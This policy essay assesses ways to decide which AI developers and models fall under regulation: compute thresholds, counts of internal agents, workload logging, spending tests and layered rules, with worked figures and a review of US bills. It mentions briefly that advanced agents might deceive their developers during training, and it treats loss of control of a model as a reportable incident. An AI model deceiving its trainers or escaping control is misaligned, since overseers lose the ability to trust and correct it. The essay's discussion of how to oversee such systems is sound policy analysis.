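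Röttger and colleagues are concerned about bias. A chatbot that slightly favours one side of a political question has little effect on one person, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people consult it. The model doesn't have to be especially capable to do this, so training compute is a poor way to identify the risk. They think that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that its harms are almost certainly happening already. They leave out models in critical settings such as hospitals or power grids, where a model with few users could do serious damage.

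*California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), the ballot initiative described in the previous section, covers both situations. Under its interim rules, a company would generally have to notify the proposed commission before offering a system to more than 5 million new Californian users within six months, or before first deploying a system in certain fields, including medical diagnosis and the control of critical infrastructure.

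None of these counts would cover the second company in the first section, which uses its 1.2×10^26 FLOP model only internally. It has no business users or registered end-users, even if every engineer depends on the model. Counting employees as users would hardly help, because 200 researchers directing 100,000 agents would still count as 200 users. A developer that kept a model in-house because it considered the model too dangerous to sell would also have a lower count, which is the opposite of what a regulator would want. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot count the people who run the model on their own machines.

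*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls thresholds based on compute or users imperfect but often necessary, and advises policymakers to settle the goal before choosing the measure. The number of users is a sensible measure if the goal is to limit bias in popular products, but the wrong one for automated research inside a developer.

### How much compute a workforce of agents uses

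Agent compute rises whether the agents work for customers or for the developer. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agents for 30 days, or 2.592×10^6 seconds. Each agent produces 50 tokens a second, and the model needs 2×10^11 FLOP per token:

100,000 × 50 × (2.592×10^6) ≈ 1.3×10^13 tokens

(1.3×10^13) × (2×10^11) ≈ 2.6×10^24 FLOP

These agents work 72 million hours in the month, the same as 450,000 people working 160 hours each, although an agent's hour may be worth much more or less than a person's. Yet the compute they use that month is only 2.6% of California's training threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so they would have to run for more than three years to reach it.

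Legislators therefore can't apply the training threshold to inference unchanged, because this workforce would reach it only after running for three years. A threshold for agent compute needs a period as well as an amount, such as 10^24 FLOP in any 30 days. About 39,000 of these agents would together reach that level.

A threshold based on the rate of computation would also work. The appendixes to Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* give an example of a cap on AI of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for inference. The 100,000 agents in the example together use 10^18 FLOP per second, or 1% of the inference cap. But Aguirre's rate covers the computation that contributes to a particular series of outputs. If the agents work on unrelated tasks, each has its own rate of 10^13 FLOP per second, ten million times below the cap. A law aimed at workforces would have to define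 the rate as the total for all of a developer's agents.

Counting agents would be simpler but can be misleading. The 50,000 agents in the first section's example run on a larger model, which needs 8×10^11 FLOP per token. At the same speed, they would use 5.2×10^24 FLOP a month, twice as much as the 100,000 agents here.

FLOP is also a flawed measure, because agent compute can fall while the agents do the same work. It falls by half, for example, if the developer moves them to an equally capable model of half the size. Ansari warns that better algorithms weaken any rule that uses compute to identify powerful inference, just as they weaken training thresholds.

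The calculation also leaves out the tokens that agents read. A coding agent may read far more tokens than it writes, though software can store and reuse some of the results of processing them. A statute would need to specify whether tokens read count, and how to treat those whose processing is reused.

Running this many agents is a small expense for a large developer. Nvidia's H100 chip has a rated speed of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 5–20% of their rated speed in reinforcement learning, because so much of it is inference. If the same range applies here, the agents need between 5,000 and 20,000 chips. With 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, they cost about $15 million a month, or $150 per agent.

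Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s in December 2025. The 100,000 agents would have used between 0.4% and 1.7% of that capacity. Nobody could detect them from the company's electricity bill or its total chip rentals, so a regulator would need records of what the chips were running.

### Logging compute by workload

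Dean and Larsen (2026) designed such a record in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It is meant to verify whether AI companies have slowed down, based on how much computing power they use to make models more capable. Each company would keep a database of all its computing in GPU-hours, with every job marked as research and development, inference for customers, internal inference, or monitoring. Each entry would include the time, the type of chip and who ran the job, plus the model and number of tokens for inference.

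Related entries also link to each other, such as those for an internal agent and a research job it starts. An auditor could use these links to find out how much of the company's research was started by agents on their own. California does not require developers to report this.

The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimate how much capacity was idle. AI and staff would together sort the work into capabilities research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. The company would also describe about 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers.

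Dean and Larsen think this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to misreport. No company has tried the full scheme.

An error of 6% is small enough for verifying a slowdown in which capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, as in another of their examples, but it may be too large for an agent-compute trigger. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, the error at Anthropic in December 2025 would have been about 71,000 H100-equivalents, at least three times what the 100,000 agents need. A trigger of 10^24 FLOP a month corresponds to only about 4,000 chips running at 10% of their rated speed.

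This hardly matters for the largest developers, since their internal agents probably use far more than the trigger level and a regulator could presume that they exceed it. The measurement has to be accurate for mid-sized companies. At a company with 50,000 chips, 6% is 3,000, which is still close to the trigger level. An auditor there would do better to add up the tokens from internal accounts than to rely on the overall split.

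A trigger based on the share of a company's compute used for agents would avoid some of this difficulty. But it would cover a start-up that uses 60% of its 1,000 chips for agents before a company that uses 5% of its million chips, even though the larger company runs agents on about 80 times as many chips.

### What regulators can count and verify

Ansari's taxonomy helps show which parts of this are ready. It covers six ways to monitor inference, seven to verify what a company reports about it and seven to restrict it. Ansari judged each mainly from academic papers and the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The table lists those most relevant to measuring agent compute.

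| Method | What it provides | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Token accounting | Tokens read and written in each request | In commercial use |
| Reasoning and cache accounting | Separate counts for reasoning and for reused text | In commercial use |
| Account identity and request tracing | Which account sent a request | In commercial use |
| Workload classification | The kind of work, inferred from which parts of the model are active | About 2 to 3 years |
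| Attestation by secure hardware | Evidence that a particular model ran in a protected environment | About 2 to 3 years |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | Proof that a particular model produced an output | About 5 to 10 years of research |
| Energy monitoring per request | Electricity used by each request | Speculative |

A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings, agreed with five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two. "In commercial use" means that companies already sell the technology, but a regulator may not be able to rely on it. AI companies count tokens because they charge for them, and a customer who thinks a bill is wrong can complain. But when a developer uses its own model, it runs the model, sends the requests and keeps the log. The methods that could prove the log correct without trusting the company need more work, so for now a regulator would have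 to send auditors.

An outside customer would struggle to run 100,000 agents without the AI company noticing. According to Ansari, the highest numbered tier in Anthropic's published limits allows 10 million input tokens a minute. The agents in the example write 300 million tokens a minute, not counting what they read. A customer on that scale would need a special contract, so a law could require AI companies to report such customers.

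Compute is also easy to misclassify. Dean and Larsen define internal inference to include coding agents, model evaluations and the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. The EU already counts those attempts as training compute, so a law that used the whole category as its trigger would count the same operations twice. It could also cover a company that trains a lot but runs few agents.

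Safety research is even harder to separate from capabilities research, because most projects probably contribute to both, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out. That proposal would require developers to use a minimum share of compute, perhaps 25%, for safety research and to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. Auditors could then check whether the company had published its work without having to judge the work's purpose. A reporting trigger can avoid the problem more simply by counting all internal agents. The count would include some harmless work, such as answering staff questions about holidays, but reporting burdens a company much less than a limit on its research would.

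Dean and Larsen need the distinction because they want to verify a slowdown. IFP, a Washington think tank that proposes thresholds for particular kinds of automated AI research, would need it too. A company that exceeded one of those thresholds would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers.

Privacy depends on how much the auditor needs to read. Adding up tokens doesn't require anyone to see the text, but classifying the work often does. Dean and Larsen would have companies log transcripts except for customers whose contracts forbid the company to retain them, so auditors would know how much compute those customers used but not what for. Other customers' transcripts may already have been deleted. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, according to Ansari, so an auditor who came every three months would miss about two-thirds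 of them. A trigger limited to internal agents mostly avoids customer privacy issues, but the transcripts would be full of trade secrets.

None of these systems covers a model that people download and run themselves. If a company runs the model on rented chips, the cloud provider knows how many hours the company bought but not necessarily what it used them for. If the company owns the chips, only the company knows how much it ran them and why. Any reporting duty would therefore have to fall on whoever runs the agents, who may never have trained a model.

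This gap is less serious for a workforce trigger than for a rule against misuse. A single H100 at 10% of its rated speed performs about 2.6×10^20 FLOP in 30 days, so a hobbyist would need nearly 4,000 such chips to reach 10^24 in that time. The trigger would mainly miss organisations with thousands of their own chips.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws cover large AI developers rather than particular models. Its sample statute applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and the paper mentions spending on compute alone as another option.

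Ball and Ramakrishnan take financial regulation as their model. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because AI systems change all the time and the danger often comes from how the company operates. Approving each drug makes sense because a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory. Regulators supervise the whole bank because a failure in one part of it can make products from another part dangerous overnight.

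Some of their examples involve no property of a model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Another company might have a highly capable agent without secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model with it. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but together they could be. Hundreds of small models working together raise a similar problem, because each may be far below a training-compute threshold.

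Covering the company also removes the need to decide what counts as a new model. Under SB 53, a developer can add reinforcement learning to a model for months, and it is unclear when in that process the developer's duties start. A company-wide law could instead require regular reports on major new capabilities in anything the developer is training, storing or running, and an extra report before any decision likely to increase capability substantially. The reports would include models that the developer never releases.

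Lawmakers could get much of this benefit while keeping the present threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a mixed design in which a company that has trained even one model with 10^26 FLOP has duties covering all its risky activities. SB 53 only partly follows this design, because it attaches most duties to frontier models. If California extended those duties to everything a large frontier developer runs, they would cover the Claude models now below the threshold, as long as Anthropic had trained one model above it.

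### Revenue or research spending

Revenue is easy to verify from audited accounts, but it would miss the start-up in the section on internal use, which has no sales. That start-up's training run of 5×10^26 FLOP would still cost about $800 million, assuming H100s that cost $2 an hour each and run at 35% of their rated speed. Its other research would almost certainly take its total spending past $1 billion, because the final training run is usually a small part of a developer's research spending.

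Epoch AI's estimates for three companies show how small. They cover spending on computing power only, so they leave out salaries.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
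| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The remaining 77–90% went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, so final training runs made up about 7% of its total compute spending. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference. These figures do not show how much compute went to internal agents.

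The estimates are rough. They measure spending, not FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs do. OpenAI's figures come from documents it showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of that year. But the final runs would still be a minority even if the shares were off by a factor of two.

At present, a test of $1 billion in research spending would probably cover much the same companies as a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A company that spent just under $1 billion, all of it on compute, could afford about 6×10^25 to 1.4×10^26 FLOP of final training, assuming the same range of shares for final runs as in the table. The two tests would differ if a company moved money from pretraining into experiments or research agents, because its largest training run would shrink but its research spending would not. The 100,000 agents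 would add about $175 million a year to research spending if they worked on AI research. They would add nothing if they traded stocks, although a company that was already covered could still have to report them.

Companies have their own spending data, and for listed companies some of it is public. Epoch AI could study MiniMax and Z.ai because both disclosed their compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Large corporate groups are harder to assess from outside. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025 was between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because Google doesn't say how it divides its chips between DeepMind and the rest of the company.

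Accounting rules can also change the result. OpenAI's documents showed $1 billion of research compute for 2024, but it was spreading the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion. A statute would have to specify whether it covers money spent in the year or the expense shown in the accounts.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that such ambiguities create loopholes, and they want accounting standards that do not discourage companies from reducing risks. If safety testing counts as research spending, a developer at $990 million has a reason not to spend another $20 million on it. Excluding safety work would remove that disincentive but would again require auditors to separate safety research from capabilities research.

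Oldham's initiative relies less on any single number. A company meets its size test if it satisfies two of six conditions:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year in AI research spending
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- training compute above 10^26 FLOP
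- more than 500 AI staff worldwide

The start-up with no revenue would qualify on size because of its training compute and the money it has raised. But the initiative also has a capability threshold, so size alone would not bring the start-up under the law.

### Small companies with dangerous models

A company might try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. SB 53 already combines affiliates' revenue.

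They have more trouble with the objection that a small company could build a dangerous model. Epoch AI's figures strengthen this objection, because final training runs are such a small part of the cost. A competitor that already knew which methods worked could in principle skip most of the experiments and spend well under $1 billion. Epoch AI found only mixed evidence that followers do this. MiniMax spent a larger share on final training than OpenAI, as one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai's share was similar to OpenAI's.

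Distillation costs even less. The student model in the section on post-training took 5×10^24 FLOP, including the compute to generate its training examples, which would cost roughly $10 million at the same prices.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large companies may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They argue it would still be necessary, because the leading developers will have the most capable agents and will face some dangers that others do not, such as sophisticated deception during training. A separate law could cover a manageable number of smaller companies with dangerous models, but the number probably wouldn't stay manageable for long. Strict controls on who may own or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore spend heavily on making critical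 infrastructure harder to attack, and admit they have no very good answer to the wider problem.

Their reply is convincing for automated AI research, which takes thousands of chips and a lot of money, so a company that does it on a large scale is unlikely to be small. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, where one model that gives a few correct answers could be enough, and its developer might have spent $10 million.

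## Training compute as a first filter among several triggers

Heim and Koessler intended training compute to be a first filter, with capability tests used afterwards to decide which safeguards a model needs. They also wanted the threshold to make companies spend money on understanding the risks. A regulator could demand some precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, but should be able to lift them if the tests show little risk.

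A first filter resembles medical screening, in that a false alarm leads to a second test but a missed case gets no follow-up. The threshold should therefore be low, and the first obligation it triggers should be light. Suppose that lowering a threshold brings in 20 more models, 5 of them dangerous, and that a first examination costs $1 million per model. Finding each dangerous model then costs $4 million. If a catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the examinations pay for themselves if finding each dangerous model lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.4 percentage points.

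The defence of training compute as a first filter applies only partly to California's SB 53, which sets a high threshold and provides no further check on models below it. The defence fits the EU's AI Act better, because the Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above that threshold can argue for an exemption.

### How the defence holds up in 2026

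Before a large pretraining run starts, developers still know roughly how much compute it will use. They are less able to predict the compute for reinforcement learning that they add month by month. A company's research budget is also available before training starts, so compute is no longer the only early signal.

The best argument for a compute filter is that legislatures need a simpler test to decide which companies must allow evaluations or hand over logs of agent compute. An evaluator can't test a model inside a company's data centre unless the company agrees or a law compels it. METR's staff could study Anthropic from the inside because Anthropic let them in. Getting logs of agent compute also requires consent or legal compulsion, and a law that compels companies to provide either kind of data needs some other way to determine which companies it covers.

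Training compute only partly solves this, because California leaves companies to work out whether they have crossed the threshold. After the company's disclosure in December, Nesov cut an estimate of the compute behind Anthropic's Opus 4 models by a factor of four. A regulator can check revenue or research spending more easily, at least for companies that publish audited accounts.

Defenders also argue that extra inference compute adds most to models that already had a lot of training, so a threshold still picks out the strongest systems. The evidence is mixed. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of two open OpenAI models, the larger gained more from extra tokens on a hard test and the smaller gained more on an easier one. The argument supports using a threshold to identify the strongest models, but it doesn't show that models below the threshold are safe, since a model can be dangerous without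 being the strongest.

Heim and Koessler were least accurate in predicting how well the measure would work over time. They expected better algorithms to gradually weaken the link between compute and risk. But OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. They also thought the exact counting method hardly mattered while training compute was growing fourfold a year. But it matters when a leading company's models are close to the threshold, because changing the number format alone can double the count.

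They did say that regulators should add other measures if scaling laws stopped holding and compute became a worse guide to risk. The scaling laws for pretraining still hold, but GPT-4o and o3 had very different abilities despite having almost the same pretraining loss. On that evidence, regulators should add other measures now.

### Hooker's critique

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker questioned training compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds might soon become obsolete. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her statement that many improvements "dramatically improve performance but are currently completely ignored by compute thresholds". They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argued that a threshold encourages providers to keep models just below it without making them any less dangerous.

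Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper raised relevant challenges but lacked nuance about the purpose of thresholds and described the existing rules inaccurately. If a threshold only starts an examination, it can be useful even when many models above it turn out to be harmless. This is a good answer to the complaint about false alarms, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, which are never examined.

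Hooker's warning about obsolescence has come true for the 10^26 threshold, but because it covers too few models rather than too many. At the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, no known model had crossed 10^26 operations and about 20 had crossed 10^25. A developer that used 2×10^25 FLOP then and increased its compute fourfold a year would have used 3.2×10^26 two years later. Given that trend, the main worry was that the threshold would soon cover too many models. But the company with the best public model says it trained most of the year's releases with less than a third of that amount.

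Wachter's concern has less support so far. Efficient training saves money with or without a law, and Anthropic has asked for a threshold that would cover more of its own models. A company that wanted to avoid SB 53 could still do what Wachter describes, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

### How a layered rule would work

Heim and Koessler suggested combining training compute with capability evaluations, to identify the most capable models, and with user numbers, to identify the most widely used ones. After two more years of evidence, a legislature could write a rule with three layers.

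In the first stage, a developer files a short notice if it plans to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The notice gives the planned training compute and says whether staff will use the model internally. In the second stage, an approved evaluator tests the system, and the result determines the developer's other duties. If the score is low, the developer has no further duties until it changes the system substantially. If the score is high, the developer must publish a safety framework, report incidents and undergo an outside audit. In the third stage, the developer regularly reports how it uses the model, and a large change in that use leads to a new test.

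The company in the first section, with a model at 3.6×10^25 FLOP and 50,000 research agents, would file a notice when it reserved its chips. If its agents could complete 40-hour research tasks, it would also report every 90 days on how many it ran and what they could do without approval. Its agents use about 5.2×10^24 FLOP a month. Doubling their number would raise this to about 10^25 without changing the training total, and the regulator could order a retest.

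The third layer has some political support. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

How a legislature combines the conditions matters as much as the thresholds it sets. Each condition added with "or" covers more developers, while each one added with "and" exempts more. A draft AI law that Chinese scholars published in 2024 refers to models that reach a certain level in "compute, parameters, or scale of use", according to Pistillo and Villalobos. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both a compute and a revenue threshold. For a filter, "or" is usually better, since developers who don't belong can be released after the evaluation.

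A layered system also costs more to run because the regulator needs evaluators, computing time and staff who can read the reports. If the regulator lacks these, developers will either wait months for a second-layer test or carry on without one. A legislature might also attach the heavy duties to the first layer because that is easier to draft, and the low threshold would then burden small companies whose models no one had examined.

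### Four cases

Four invented models show how differently the triggers work. The results depend on these assumptions:

- The first three models can complete 40-hour AI research tasks, which is the ability the law is meant to catch. The fourth cannot, and has no other dangerous ability.
- Each of the first three belongs to a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue and $1.5 billion in research spending. The fourth belongs to a firm with $20 million in revenue and $150 million in research spending.
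- The two public models from large developers each have 20,000 business users in the EU, and their developers run few agents of their own. The small firm has 500 registered business users.
- The third developer runs 100,000 research agents, which use 2.6×10^24 FLOP a month.
- Every rule applies to internal models, and evaluators have full access.

A correct trigger covers the first three models but not the fourth. The loss trigger is set at the first model's loss, which the others don't reach because they had less pretraining. The combined training and inference row uses Ord's coefficient of 0.7 and assumes ten times the usual inference per task, which multiplies each model's total by about five.

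| Trigger | Public model, 2×10^26 FLOP | Public reasoning model, 5×10^25 | Same model, research agents only | Small firm's open model, 3×10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 | Covers | Wrongly omits | Wrongly omits | Rightly omits |
| Training compute above 10^25 | Covers | Covers | Covers | Wrongly includes |
| Training compute above 10^25, large developers only | Covers | Covers | Covers | Rightly omits |
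| Training and inference combined, above 10^26 | Covers | Covers | Covers | Wrongly includes |
| Pretraining loss | Covers | Wrongly omits | Wrongly omits | Rightly omits |
| Capability evaluation | Covers | Covers | Covers | Rightly omits |
| 10,000 business users in the EU | Covers | Covers | Wrongly omits | Rightly omits |
| Internal agent compute above 10^24 FLOP in 30 days | Wrongly omits | Wrongly omits | Covers | Rightly omits |
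| Revenue above $500 million | Covers | Covers | Covers | Rightly omits |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Covers | Covers | Covers | Rightly omits |
| Layered rule | Covers | Covers | Covers | Requires a notice, then releases |

Four of the single triggers classify every case correctly, but each depends on a convenient assumption. The capability evaluation works only because the evaluator knows the internal model exists and can test it. Without access, it would miss the third case. The two size tests and the lower compute threshold for large developers work because the only harmless model belongs to the only small firm.

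Suppose instead that the small firm's model could help someone make a biological weapon. The model should then be covered, and the 10^25 threshold would cover it, while triggers based on the developer's size would not. An evaluation would catch the danger in time only if somebody required one before the firm published the weights, because the firm can't recall them afterwards. A compute threshold with no revenue condition is most useful in this case, because it requires notice before release from a firm that no size test would reach.

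A developer might also use 2×10^26 FLOP to train a badly designed model that can't do the research tasks. Every training-compute trigger would still apply, as would the size tests. Under the layered rule, the developer would have no duties beyond filing a notice and taking the test.

Wrongly including the small firm would also burden it much more under the EU Act than under SB 53, which places only light duties on developers with little revenue.

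### Triggers in the federal bills

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three main proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first of them, the FRONTIER Act, in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) uses the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the count includes the original training run and any "substantial modification", and the bill also names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the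 threshold fall into three tiers based on their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a published safety framework and a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also an assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

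The description of the lowest tier's duties comes from *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post. The spending test for a large developer works out to $333 million a year, a third of the figure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute. The bill counts spending even if the accounts spread it over several years, which avoids the ambiguity in OpenAI's figures. It also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a company just below a tier has a small reason to test less.

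A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to leave the lowest tier. A start-up that has raised billions but sells nothing would stay in that tier, even if it had trained a model with 5×10^26 FLOP.

The duties in the July text improve on those in SB 53. Loss of control of a frontier model is a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified if one of the models involved was above the compute threshold. A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, even if that use is not "extensive". The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, including inside the company, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post. None of these provisions would cover the second, third or fourth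 model in the table, because all three are below 10^26.

Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting by frontier developers. That could have prevented California from lowering its own threshold. According to Transformer, none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

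Transformer reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. That would give the regulator more power over public models than any California or New York law does. But a developer that keeps a model for its own research agents never releases it, so this requirement alone would miss the third case however Congress defined "advanced."

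Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports for frontier models and allow emergency action against dangerous ones. The November announcement of its outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), gives no threshold but promises a law "built to adapt as the technology changes". Maloy says in the announcement that companies should show they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use". A company could have thousands of staff and agents using a model it never sells, so whether that promise extends to internal deployment will depend on how the law defines use.

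Transformer reports two features of the SAFE AI Act that a training-compute threshold could not support alone. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, where they could learn about models that outsiders don't know exist. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, but it would need some measure of capability to enforce that limit. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

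### Who may change the threshold

Any fixed compute threshold will need changing, so the power to change it matters about as much as its initial value. The European Commission can amend its threshold and, as Pistillo and Villalobos note, add benchmarks and other indicators. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the legislature.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. At least every two years, the official would decide whether an increase was warranted, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If the official concluded that models became dangerous at 3×10^25 FLOP, the official still could not lower the threshold from 10^26.

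Letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it made sense when the main worry was that growing training runs would bring more companies under the law. It also assures small companies that an official won't extend the law to them. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal put a stricter control in their 2025 bill, which would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition but require Congress to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

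California has twice considered more flexible rules. Under SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, the Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute threshold from January 2027, as Pistillo and Villalobos explain. A May 2024 draft went further and covered any model a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A threshold defined this way falls automatically as algorithms improve. But no known model had reached 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, so a regulator would have had to guess how well such a model would perform.

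Legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust SB 53's coverage before the bill passed. Suppose the state had kept a similar power over the compute threshold, and an agency needed six months after Anthropic's disclosure to write a new rule. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would take about 5.8×10^25 FLOP when the rule was ready. If the state instead passed a bill in 2027 that took effect in January 2028, the same capability would take about 3×10^25 FLOP by then.

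The delay would also leave more models outside the law. But an agency might not have acted within six months, and it could have used the same power to raise the threshold under pressure from industry. Opponents also reasonably argued that elected legislators should decide which companies a law binds.

A legislature could address much of that concern by limiting the power. It might let an agency move the threshold up or down between 10^25 and 10^26 operations if the agency publishes its reasons and gives 180 days' notice, the minimum delay that the FRONTIER Act sets for its own changes. Small developers would know the lowest threshold they could face, and the agency could respond to a disclosure like Anthropic's without waiting for a new bill.
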